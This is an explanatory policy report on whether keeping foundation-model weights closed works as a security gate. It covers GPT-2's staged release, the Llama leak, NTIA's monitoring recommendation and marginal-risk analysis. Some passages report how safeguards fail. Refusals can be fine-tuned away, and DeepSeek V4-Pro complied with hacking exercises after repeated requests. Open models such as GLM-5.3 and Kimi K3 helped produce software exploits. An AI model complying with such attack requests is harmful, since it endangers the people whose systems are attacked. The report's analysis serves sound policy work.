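# Open access to foundation models and the case for gatekeeping as a security measure

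## What a gatekeeper does and what releasing the weights removes

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, from answering questions to writing software. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. They can also change how it behaves, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Some developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and let customers use these closed models remotely. Others, such as the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

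A developer that keeps the weights can act as a gatekeeper. It decides who uses the model and on what terms, and it can refuse users, monitor them or cut them off. Publishing the weights gives up this control. It spreads a powerful technology beyond a handful of companies, but it also means nobody can stop a particular person from misusing it. The dispute over open models is about how to weigh these two effects.

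People often call these models open-source, but most are only open-weight. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines an open foundation model as one whose weights are widely available. The developer may withhold the training data and code, and may restrict how the model is used. An open-source model must also come with enough information about its data and code, and enough rights, for anyone to study and rebuild it. Mozilla, which advocates openness, compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for open software, and found that none included the required account of the training data (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). Some releases are fuller, such as one from a Swiss public consortium that published weights, data and training code together. A scientist needs the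 training data to trace a model's biases back to their origin, but someone can misuse the model with the weights alone.

### From internal use to public download

Developers have several options between keeping a model in-house and publishing it, and they keep different powers under each.

| Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Choose every user, record all use, change the model or shut it down |
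| Chosen outsiders, through a hosted service | Vet users before admitting them, refuse requests, monitor use, suspend accounts, update or withdraw the model |
| Anyone with an account, through a hosted service | All of the same, except that vetting shrinks to whatever the sign-up process asks for |
| Anyone with an account, with fine-tuning through the service | The same again, though customers' fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals |
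| Anyone, by download | Set licence terms and publish new versions; no control over copies already taken |

The developer's powers over outside users all depend on running the model on a computer the developer controls, which receives users' requests and sends back answers. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that whoever runs such a service can require users to identify themselves, limit how much they use it and block them at any time. The developer can also place classifiers, programs that flag harmful requests or answers, between the user and the model. When somebody finds a way around these safeguards, the developer can fix the service for everyone at once.

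Once people download a model's weights, they can run it without going through the developer's computers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the developer permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve the safeguards on copies in circulation, control who has access or withdraw the model. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but malicious users ignore it and the developer has trouble enforcing it. Training the model to refuse harmful requests before release helps somewhat, but anyone who has the weights can often train the refusals away. AISI's testers did not need to retrain DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It occasionally refused one of their hacking exercises, but complied after they asked again a few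 times.

The cost of hardware still limits access to open models to some extent. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own premises took at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Many users therefore turn to a company that hosts open models, which can monitor and suspend its customers much as a closed developer can. But a user whom one host turns away can try another, or rent general-purpose machines in the cloud and install the model there. The cost of running a model with a given level of capability also falls quickly. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance (that of the most capable models at a given time) within a year or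 less.

### Five properties of open models

Kapoor and colleagues trace the benefits and risks of open models to five properties. Access is broader, since restrictions on who may download the model are hard to enforce. Users can customise the model more deeply than a closed developer's fine-tuning service allows. They can adapt and run it locally, without sending data to anyone. The developer cannot rescind access once people have copies, because it can ask websites to stop distributing the file but people can keep sharing it with one another. By default, the developer also sees none of the use, so it cannot monitor or moderate it.

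Several of these five properties bring both benefits and risks. The freedom to customise lets researchers improve a model in languages its developer neglected, but it also lets others strip out the model's refusals. Local use allows a hospital to keep patient records in the building and a criminal to keep requests out of sight. Irrevocability can help scientists, because a downloaded copy stays as it was, whereas a closed developer can alter or retire a model halfway through a study. AISI counts that dependability among the benefits of open weights.

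### Checkpoints, market power and accountability

This report has so far used "gatekeeper" in the security sense, to mean a party that decides whether a given person may do a given thing with a model. In debates on competition, the word means a firm with market power that other businesses must go through to reach customers or essential tools, which lets it set its terms. A company can be one kind of gatekeeper without being the other, since a small company can vet its users carefully and a dominant one can sell to anyone without vetting them.

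A leading closed developer can easily be both, since the same accounts, servers and terms of service serve both purposes. Terms that forbid hacking can also forbid customers to build a product that competes with the developer's own, a restriction Kapoor and colleagues mention in passing. They are more concerned that the developer of a closed model alone decides what counts as acceptable behaviour for everyone who uses it. Downstream developers, who build on another party's model, can change an open model to follow different rules. Keeping the checkpoint therefore also leaves the power to set these rules with a few firms, unless someone else runs or supervises the checkpoint.

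Openness makes developers easier to hold to account. Outside researchers, auditors and journalists can inspect an open model and test its developer's claims about it. Kapoor and colleagues also cite a 2023 index in which the major open developers tended to disclose more than the closed ones. But inspecting the weights does not reveal where the training data came from or how the model affected people.

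Releasing the weights makes users harder to hold to account. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and said that it had banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery partly to the closed system on which Claude runs. If the same people had run an open model on their own machines, no company would have had accounts to ban or a record to report. But monitoring also reduces privacy, because a company that can spot a weapons project can also read a customer's confidential work.

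When an open model causes harm, it is often unclear who was responsible for preventing it. Kapoor and colleagues observed in 2024 that no settled norms divided responsibility for safety between an open model's developer and its users.

### The argument in premises

The case for gatekeeping as a security measure comes down to three premises.

1. Publishing a model's weights lowers the barriers to using and building on advanced AI, and spreads power over it beyond a few firms.
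2. Publishing the weights also removes, for good, the one party able to control how people use the model.
3. For a model with dangerous enough capabilities, that loss outweighs the gain.

If all three hold, somebody should keep the weights of such models, at least until others can defend against what the models can do.

The second premise is close to plain fact, with two qualifications. Hosting companies can still monitor the customers who choose to use them, and the control a developer gives up by releasing the weights may have been weaker than it looked. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is inherently safe, because users also get past the safeguards on hosted services.

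The first premise is partly a forecast. Free weights clearly lower the cost of building on a model, but how far they disperse power is an empirical question, and there are reasons to expect less than enthusiasts hope. Training still costs money. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models would cost around $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices. The markets for chips and computing stay concentrated however many models people give away. Open developers also lack the usage records that help closed developers improve their products.

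Most of the disagreement is over the third premise, which needs evidence of marginal risk, the risk that an open release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already pose. A language model's explanation of how a pathogen spreads adds little risk if a library book or web search would provide an equally good one. Kapoor and colleagues, who proposed a six-step test for measuring marginal risk, found in early 2024 that it differed sharply from one misuse to another. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models had already done demonstrable harm and no good defence seemed likely soon.

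Their judgement on software flaws rested on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not shift the advantage to attackers. Evidence from 2026 challenges that assumption. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so the attacks would have worked on people who had no update to install. This is strong evidence of what an open model can do, but weaker evidence of marginal risk, which depends on what the same attacker could have done with a closed model or by hand.

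Measurement alone will not settle the third premise, because it also involves weighing unlike things against each other. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not provide a way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and that it leaves out what is lost by withholding a model. For some people that loss is large. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander calls open weights the only way an AI can truly be its user's property, while accepting that they remove the possibility of gatekeeping.

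He would still not restrict them yet. He expects misuse to worsen gradually, so a costly wave of hacking or a small biological attack would lead governments to impose a ban long before a catastrophe. He thinks the best counterargument is that attempts at bioterrorism are rare and AI progress is fast, so there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. A second counterargument is that release is irreversible. A ban after the first disaster would stop later releases but would not remove copies already downloaded. Waiting is therefore safe only if the model used in the first disaster cannot be used to do something much worse.

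### How far open models trail closed ones

Restricting access to the best closed models withholds a capability only until an open model has it. AISI treats the interval as time for defenders with access to the closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards.

Researchers estimate the interval by finding when a closed model first matched an open model's score on a test. They differ mainly in which tests they use. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. AISI ran two open models on 70 short hacking tasks and on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which the model has to carry out a whole attack; one of these has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mozilla fitted a trend to data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind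 on cyber* uses an Epoch index of hacking ability alone. The newest figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses scores from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company.

| Estimate | Date | What the tests cover | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
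| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability | 93 days for the best open model, 177 for the best American one |

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones cluster around three or four months for general capability. For hacking, which matters more to the security argument, the estimates are longer and vary more. AISI's estimate comes from two kinds of test. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, the strongest open model AISI tried, matched closed models released four months earlier. On cyber ranges, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older, though AISI gives that result less weight because it has fewer ranges than tasks. Both ends of this estimate are lower than the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of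 2025, although the cyber-range result still falls within that older span. Barry's later estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because he used a different index and a newer model, GLM-5.3.

The lag between closed and open models also depends on the day it is measured. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, a closed model had reached the same score 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

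A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023, though AISI cautioned that its figures did not predict whether open models would repeat them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model for hacking at its release, but "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. When the strongest models improve that fast, a four-month delay denies attackers a good deal of hacking ability during that time. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so they may have had more than four months to prepare.

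## GPT-2 and Llama, two early attempts to limit who could use a model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version. It released the full model's weights within nine months, though not the training data. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its Llama models only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week the weights were on a file-sharing network.

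### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, it could write several paragraphs of plausible prose, though it usually needed a few tries. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people might use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam and abuse. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data, and published only a much smaller version. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) described this as the first time a major research group was known to have kept AI work secret on safety grounds.

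OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first while the field discussed what to do. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

In May the company replaced its refusal with a plan it called staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions, studying the effects of each before releasing the next.

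| Date in 2019 | Largest version anyone could download | Access to larger versions |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI kept them |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI shared them with partners in AI and security research |
| 20 August | 774 million | Four research institutions were studying the full model |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | No larger version remained |

OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. When deciding on the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would build an equivalent, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It judged that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million version.

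### What OpenAI learned by November

Researchers at Cornell University, one of the four partners, asked people how credible they found text from different versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. OpenAI treated the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. This was an early argument from marginal risk, but OpenAI had set the baseline itself by publishing the 774-million version in August. The increase in credibility over the 355-million version, which was public in May, was more than four times as large.

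Another partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, something extremists could also have done.

OpenAI also built a program to recognise GPT-2's writing, which identified about 95% of the full model's text. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in everyday use would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. The difference matters because most text online is written by people, and a detector that misjudged one human-written post in twenty would wrongly flag 50,000 out of every million. OpenAI concluded that detection would also need human judgement and information about where a text came from.

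It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" by November, though it conceded that it couldn't know of every threat.

### Whether the danger was overstated

Many academics thought OpenAI had exaggerated. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction among language researchers as largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, told VentureBeat that withholding the model hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious people from building their own copy. But Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, told Axios that OpenAI had done the right thing, though it had explained it badly.

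Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online AI magazine The Gradient, made the fullest case for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He separated destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as edited photographs. Knowing about a virus doesn't protect anyone from it, so society has to restrict access. But a doctored photograph loses much of its power to deceive once people know how easy it is to make one, as they learned from Photoshop. Zhang therefore wanted OpenAI to publicise what GPT-2 could do and release the model to everyone, perhaps after a short delay with a fixed end date.

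His argument applies better to propaganda than to spam, which wastes people's time even if they don't believe it. He also argued that GPT-2's writing was too incoherent to be dangerous, but he had looked at the wrong page of samples. In a correction, he accepted that the model's unselected output was much closer to OpenAI's chosen examples than he had claimed.

Later events mostly favoured the critics on the size of the danger. Anyone has been able to download the full model since November 2019, and the feared wave of misuse did not follow. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, reconsidered the episode in a 2024 essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). He still thought well-founded forecasts of AI risks would eventually come true, but he admitted that he and others had a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity. He considered this a serious problem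 for anyone using such forecasts to justify present policy.

### How much time the delay bought

The delay did give researchers time to study the model. OpenAI's partners had the full version months before the public did, and if they had found something alarming, OpenAI could still have changed its plans. Researchers could also have identified the danger after publication, but by then OpenAI could not have withheld the weights.

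The time was limited, however, by how quickly others could train an equivalent. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some of them also withheld models, as the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington did with the largest versions of their text generator, Grover. But this restraint was voluntary, and any one group could end it by releasing its model. Later that month two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, which had cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to replicate. For at least the last two months of its policy, OpenAI was therefore withholding its own model of this size while the public could download another.

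The students also had to rebuild the training data, which OpenAI had withheld. Their version, OpenWebText, was useful well beyond the dispute. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported nearly 500,000 downloads a month.

Early access also raised an accountability problem, because OpenAI chose who could examine its model. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere proposed a neutral board that would decide who received a model early. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

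Staged release did not become standard practice. OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, only through a hosted service. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026), the industry instead came to rely on testing models and adding safeguards before release. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* (2026) observed that no major developer withheld another model as too dangerous until Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026. Delayed release of weights has since returned as a policy proposal.

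### The Llama leak

Meta announced Llama on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Anyone could download the code for running the models, but Meta gave the weights only to applicants it approved case by case. People in academia, government, civil society and industrial research could apply, and the licence ruled out commercial use. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks. Anyone who obtained the weights, with or without Meta's approval, could therefore get strong results from fairly modest hardware.

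On 3 March somebody uploaded the weights as a torrent, and a link appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent fetch pieces of the file from one another's computers, so no central host can delete it. The same day, somebody proposed adding the link to Meta's official documentation for Llama.

Meta then tried to remove the copies it could find. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, to take down several copies, and Hugging Face did. Two weeks later it sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site for sharing code, about a program that downloaded Llama from another source. GitHub complied the next day. These requests made the weights harder to find on well-known sites, but did not affect the torrent or the copies people already had.

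In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks before releasing Llama and what it had done since to prevent abuse. They said Meta had included so few protections that it should have expected the model to leak and spread. They also complained that Llama would write a message impersonating someone's son to ask for money, a request that OpenAI's ChatGPT refused. The letter imposed no penalty.

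Meta gave every approved applicant a complete copy of Llama's weights, so vetting could work only if all of them kept the files private and secure. A hosted service does not rely on its users to protect the weights, but its developer still has to protect them. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022 before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

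Restricting access to a model therefore requires keeping its weights secure, but that is not always enough. With GPT-2, nobody needed to steal OpenAI's weights because the students could train their own. Similarly, in April 2023 the company Together AI started a project to reproduce Llama's training data and publish the result. Competitors can also copy some of a closed model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Securing the weights delays replication the longest when a model is expensive to train and its methods are hard to work out.

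### Llama 2 and the limits of a licence

On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 in three sizes, the largest with 70 billion parameters. This time it made the weights widely available and allowed many commercial uses. It relied on a licence and an acceptable use policy, which listed prohibited uses, rather than vetting users. The Open Source Initiative objected to Meta's description of Llama as open-source, partly because of such restrictions.

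The terms dealt with both competition and misuse. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which included Meta's largest rivals, needed separate permission from Meta to use the model. The acceptable use policy banned military applications, among other things. Large companies have good reason to follow such terms because they have lawyers, assets and a reputation to protect, but someone running the model privately for a forbidden purpose has much less reason to comply, since Meta is unlikely to find out.

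In the best-known alleged breach, reported in 2024, researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army were said to have adapted an early Llama model for military use. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite the allegation as evidence that developers often have little ability to enforce their licences. They conclude that governments should worry more about who can obtain the weights than about what the licence forbids.

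The case also shows that finding the user may not help. The researchers had described their work in academic papers, so it was already public. But an American company has little prospect of winning a lawsuit against a foreign army, and even winning would not recover the weights. It is less clear how much the breach mattered. The allegation concerned an early model, and evidence that people adapted it for military use does not show that it gave them an advantage they could not have obtained elsewhere.

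Licences still have some effect on misuse, because many users get access to the model through businesses that want to stay within the law. Hugging Face and GitHub removed material within days when Meta asserted its rights over the first Llama. A hosting company could also suspend a customer for breaking the terms of Llama 2, but this would not stop anyone who runs the model privately.

### From Llama to Muse

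Meta kept publishing weights for nearly two years after Llama 2. Its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, which it never released. By then Meta had a written framework for assessing dangerous capabilities, but Özcan and colleagues found that Meta had published no assessment of Llama 4 against it. Outsiders therefore could not check whether Meta had followed the framework before releasing the weights.

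In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama in its chatbots with Muse Spark, a closed model. Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, and now decides model by model whether to publish the weights.

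## The 2024 NTIA report, which chose to monitor open models

In October 2023, three months after Meta released Llama 2, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that directed the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with downloadable weights and advise him on what to do about them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the department's agency for communications policy, did this work. After two public events and 332 written comments, NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) in July 2024.

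The order concerned "dual-use" foundation models, meaning those with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make weapons. The minimum size excluded some important models. NTIA noted that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which was too small to count, outperformed the 70-billion version of Llama 2 on several benchmarks. People were also using models well below the minimum to make sexual images of others without their consent. NTIA's remit therefore largely excluded the misuse for which Kapoor and colleagues had found considerable marginal risk.

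### Three options

NTIA considered restricting the release of weights through outright bans, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, and compulsory staged release of the kind OpenAI had tried voluntarily with GPT-2. Restrictions might keep dangerous tools from criminals and hostile states, but they would also hamper safety research and could drive investment and talent abroad. The risk would remain if other countries kept publishing similar models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

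The government could also leave the decision to developers, or promote open models through subsidies and government purchasing. This would burden companies least and give small businesses and academics more access. But officials would learn little about emerging risks and would be poorly prepared to deal with them.

NTIA recommended a third option, monitoring open models and preparing to act. It judged the evidence too weak to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and thought a ban would make better evidence harder to gather. Monitoring would also require new staff at many agencies, and any duty to disclose information would burden smaller companies most. In the meantime, each developer would still decide whether to publish its models' weights.

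### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it

NTIA proposed a monitoring cycle in which the government would first collect evidence through research, audits and tests. It would test closed models too, because NTIA expected open models to gain similar abilities within months or years. For each risk, officials would choose indicators to watch, thresholds for considering action, and possible responses.

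They would then compare the indicators with the thresholds. They would also measure what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open model matching it. A restriction works best if it takes effect within that time.

Officials would restrict access only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. They could ban a model's release or allow the public to use it only through a hosted service. They could also take measures that don't restrict the model, such as controlling laboratory materials or improving filters for fraudulent emails. NTIA acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

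The report set no thresholds, but it worked through an example in which a model helps somebody build a weapon. In that example, the response depends on how much training the person still needs and how easily they can get the materials. In the table, "models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models of certain kinds, "materials" means restricting the ingredients, and "fine-tuning" means controlling customers' fine-tuning of closed models on sensitive data.

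| Source of materials | Average adult | Hobbyist or bachelor's degree | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
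| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | No action |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

In this example, evidence that a model enabled hobbyists could always lead to restrictions on its weights, but evidence that it enabled only people with doctorates never would. If the law already controls the materials tightly and the model enables people with little training, restricting models is the only option listed.

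### The six steps of the marginal-risk test

NTIA did not explain in detail how to establish the marginal risk of a particular misuse. Kapoor and colleagues had proposed a method five months earlier, with six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
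4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to whatever open models add.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions behind the answer.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They thought this helped explain why the debate was so contentious, since researchers had been analysing different parts of the problem. They also acknowledged that the test covers only known kinds of misuse.

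One example was the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker break into or disrupt a system. The possible attackers, from lone hackers to states, already had an advantage because they needed only one flaw, while defenders had to deal with all of them. Attackers also had automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails. Defenders could use the same tools, add several layers of security and pay bounties to people who reported flaws.

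At the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence in early 2024 that malicious users had successfully automated this work with open models. They also doubted that developers of closed models could reliably detect such misuse, because security teams search for flaws too. They considered defence manageable because language models had already helped a popular fuzzer test more code, and defenders had better access to their own systems than attackers did. They therefore judged the marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would keep the better tools and invest in using them, and that improved models would not greatly favour attackers.

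### The same example in 2026

The attackers are the same in 2026, but closed and open models have become much better at finding flaws. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, gave seven models the compiled code of twelve Windows components, without source code or any hint of where the flaws were. The models had to prove each flaw by crashing Windows, and an automated judge reran every crash on fresh virtual machines and discarded duplicates. The three open models found 13 to 19 distinct flaws each, while the closed flagships found 25 to 116. Across all the experiments, the models found 146 flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months after the one they examined.

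Open models can therefore do work that Kapoor and colleagues, in 2024, had no evidence anyone was using them for. But this was a laboratory test, so it does not show that criminals have used open models this way, and crashing a program is not the same as breaking into it. The open model GLM-5.3 went further in its attacks on Firefox, but it started from published fixes.

An attacker who could use a closed flagship model freely would still do better with it than with an open model. Open models help people most when a closed developer would refuse or ban them, or when they want no record of their requests. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, helped develop attacks without refusing when AISI and CAISI jointly tested it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

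Open models can also be cheaper. Kim and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found flaws worth $68,000 in bounties, at a twentieth of the cost of the closed model Grok 4.7, which found flaws worth $57,500. That comparison may not hold for every attacker. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that users of open weights avoid a closed developer's fees but pay for computing, engineering and checking the results. A cheap model that raises many false alarms can cost more overall.

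Defence now looks harder than it did in 2024. Defenders can use the same models to search for flaws, but they then have to write fixes and get people to install them, and the Firefox attacks exploited that delay. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported AISI's warning that defenders have less time to prepare because open models are now less far behind the frontier in hacking.

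The first of the three assumptions made in 2024 still holds for defenders who can use the best closed models, but the other two are much less certain. It is therefore hard to still call the marginal risk low, though how far it has risen depends on what attackers do and how often closed developers catch them.

### Objections to judging by marginal risk

By January 2025 there was high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate openness, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research by an international group of experts. But each release raises the baseline against which the next model is judged, so the next model seems to add little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that increases that look acceptable one at a time can compound into a substantial rise in total risk. If a regulator allowed any release that raised the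 chance of some disaster by no more than 5% over the existing level, ten such releases could raise it by as much as 63%.

Supporters of the test can reply that it correctly measures what a ban would achieve, since blocking an eleventh model does nothing about the ten already public. That is a good reason to keep the test, but regulators also need a fixed limit on total risk. NTIA's weapon example contains such a limit, based on how much training a person still needs, so a series of small improvements would eventually cross it. NTIA also wrote that the existence of unsafe open models does not make it wise to release another.

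A second objection is that the evidence for restricting a model may appear only after its release, when restriction would be useless. NTIA conceded that most research examined models already released. Özcan and colleagues also caution against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety.

NTIA proposed watching closed models for early warning. It also wanted the government to decide which models should undergo testing before their developers publish the weights. Early warning helps only if the government can react before open models catch up. NTIA took about nine months to deliver its report after Biden signed the order, and AISI estimated in 2026 that open models trailed closed ones on hacking by only four to seven months. A government would need its thresholds and legal powers ready before the warning came. It would also get no warning from closed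 models if an open model reached a dangerous capability first.

Defenders of open release object that closed models are not safe either, because people can bypass their safeguards or steal their weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and a thief could remove the safeguards from models more capable than any open one. As of December 2025, however, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights.

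This objection lowers the estimated marginal risk of open release, since the fair comparison is with closed models as developers actually protect them. But it doesn't make the two kinds of release equivalent, because the developer of a closed model can still respond to misuse. A thief may also keep stolen weights private, whereas published weights are available to every attacker at once.

### What became of the recommendation

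President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order after taking office in 2025. That July his administration published an AI Action Plan that was much closer to NTIA's option of promoting openness. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), lets developers choose between open and closed release but commits the government to creating "a supportive environment for open models". It gives commercial and scientific reasons. Its geopolitical reason is that open models could become global standards and the United States should have leading ones "founded on American values". Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the support unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared.

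The plan gave NTIA the new task of bringing companies and others together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. It also backed a programme that gives researchers access to computing power, which NTIA had recommended as a way to support openness. None of the actions listed under open models involved monitoring their risks or setting thresholds for restricting them.

Government testers have since done some of the work NTIA described. CAISI has compared open models with closed ones, and AISI in Britain has measured how long open models take to match closed ones at hacking. In August 2026, the US government set out a framework for testing models. It is unclear whether any US agency built the rest of NTIA's system, a maintained list of risks with thresholds and planned responses for each. Without thresholds, officials who learn that an open model can help write working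 attacks still have to decide whether that justifies restricting the next one.

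## The EU AI Act and California's SB 1047 on open models

Lawmakers in the European Union and California were writing fixed thresholds into legislation while NTIA was deciding against them. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a narrower bill about the largest models, later that month, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Lawmakers in both places had to decide what a developer can be responsible for once other people have copies of its model.

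### What the AI Act excuses open developers from

Under the Act, foundation models are "general-purpose AI models", and a company that develops one and offers it in the EU is a "provider". The European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets these terms in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its rule of thumb is that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that offers weights for free download as part of its business counts as a provider, wherever it is based.

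Providers of these models must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, open-source providers are exempt from the requirements to supply technical documentation, inform businesses and appoint a representative. The Commission reasons that open models support research and are transparent by nature. Open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary, which makes sense because the weights do not reveal the training data.

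The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, offensive hacking and loss of control among these dangers. A provider of such a model must meet all the ordinary duties, whether or not it publishes the weights. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

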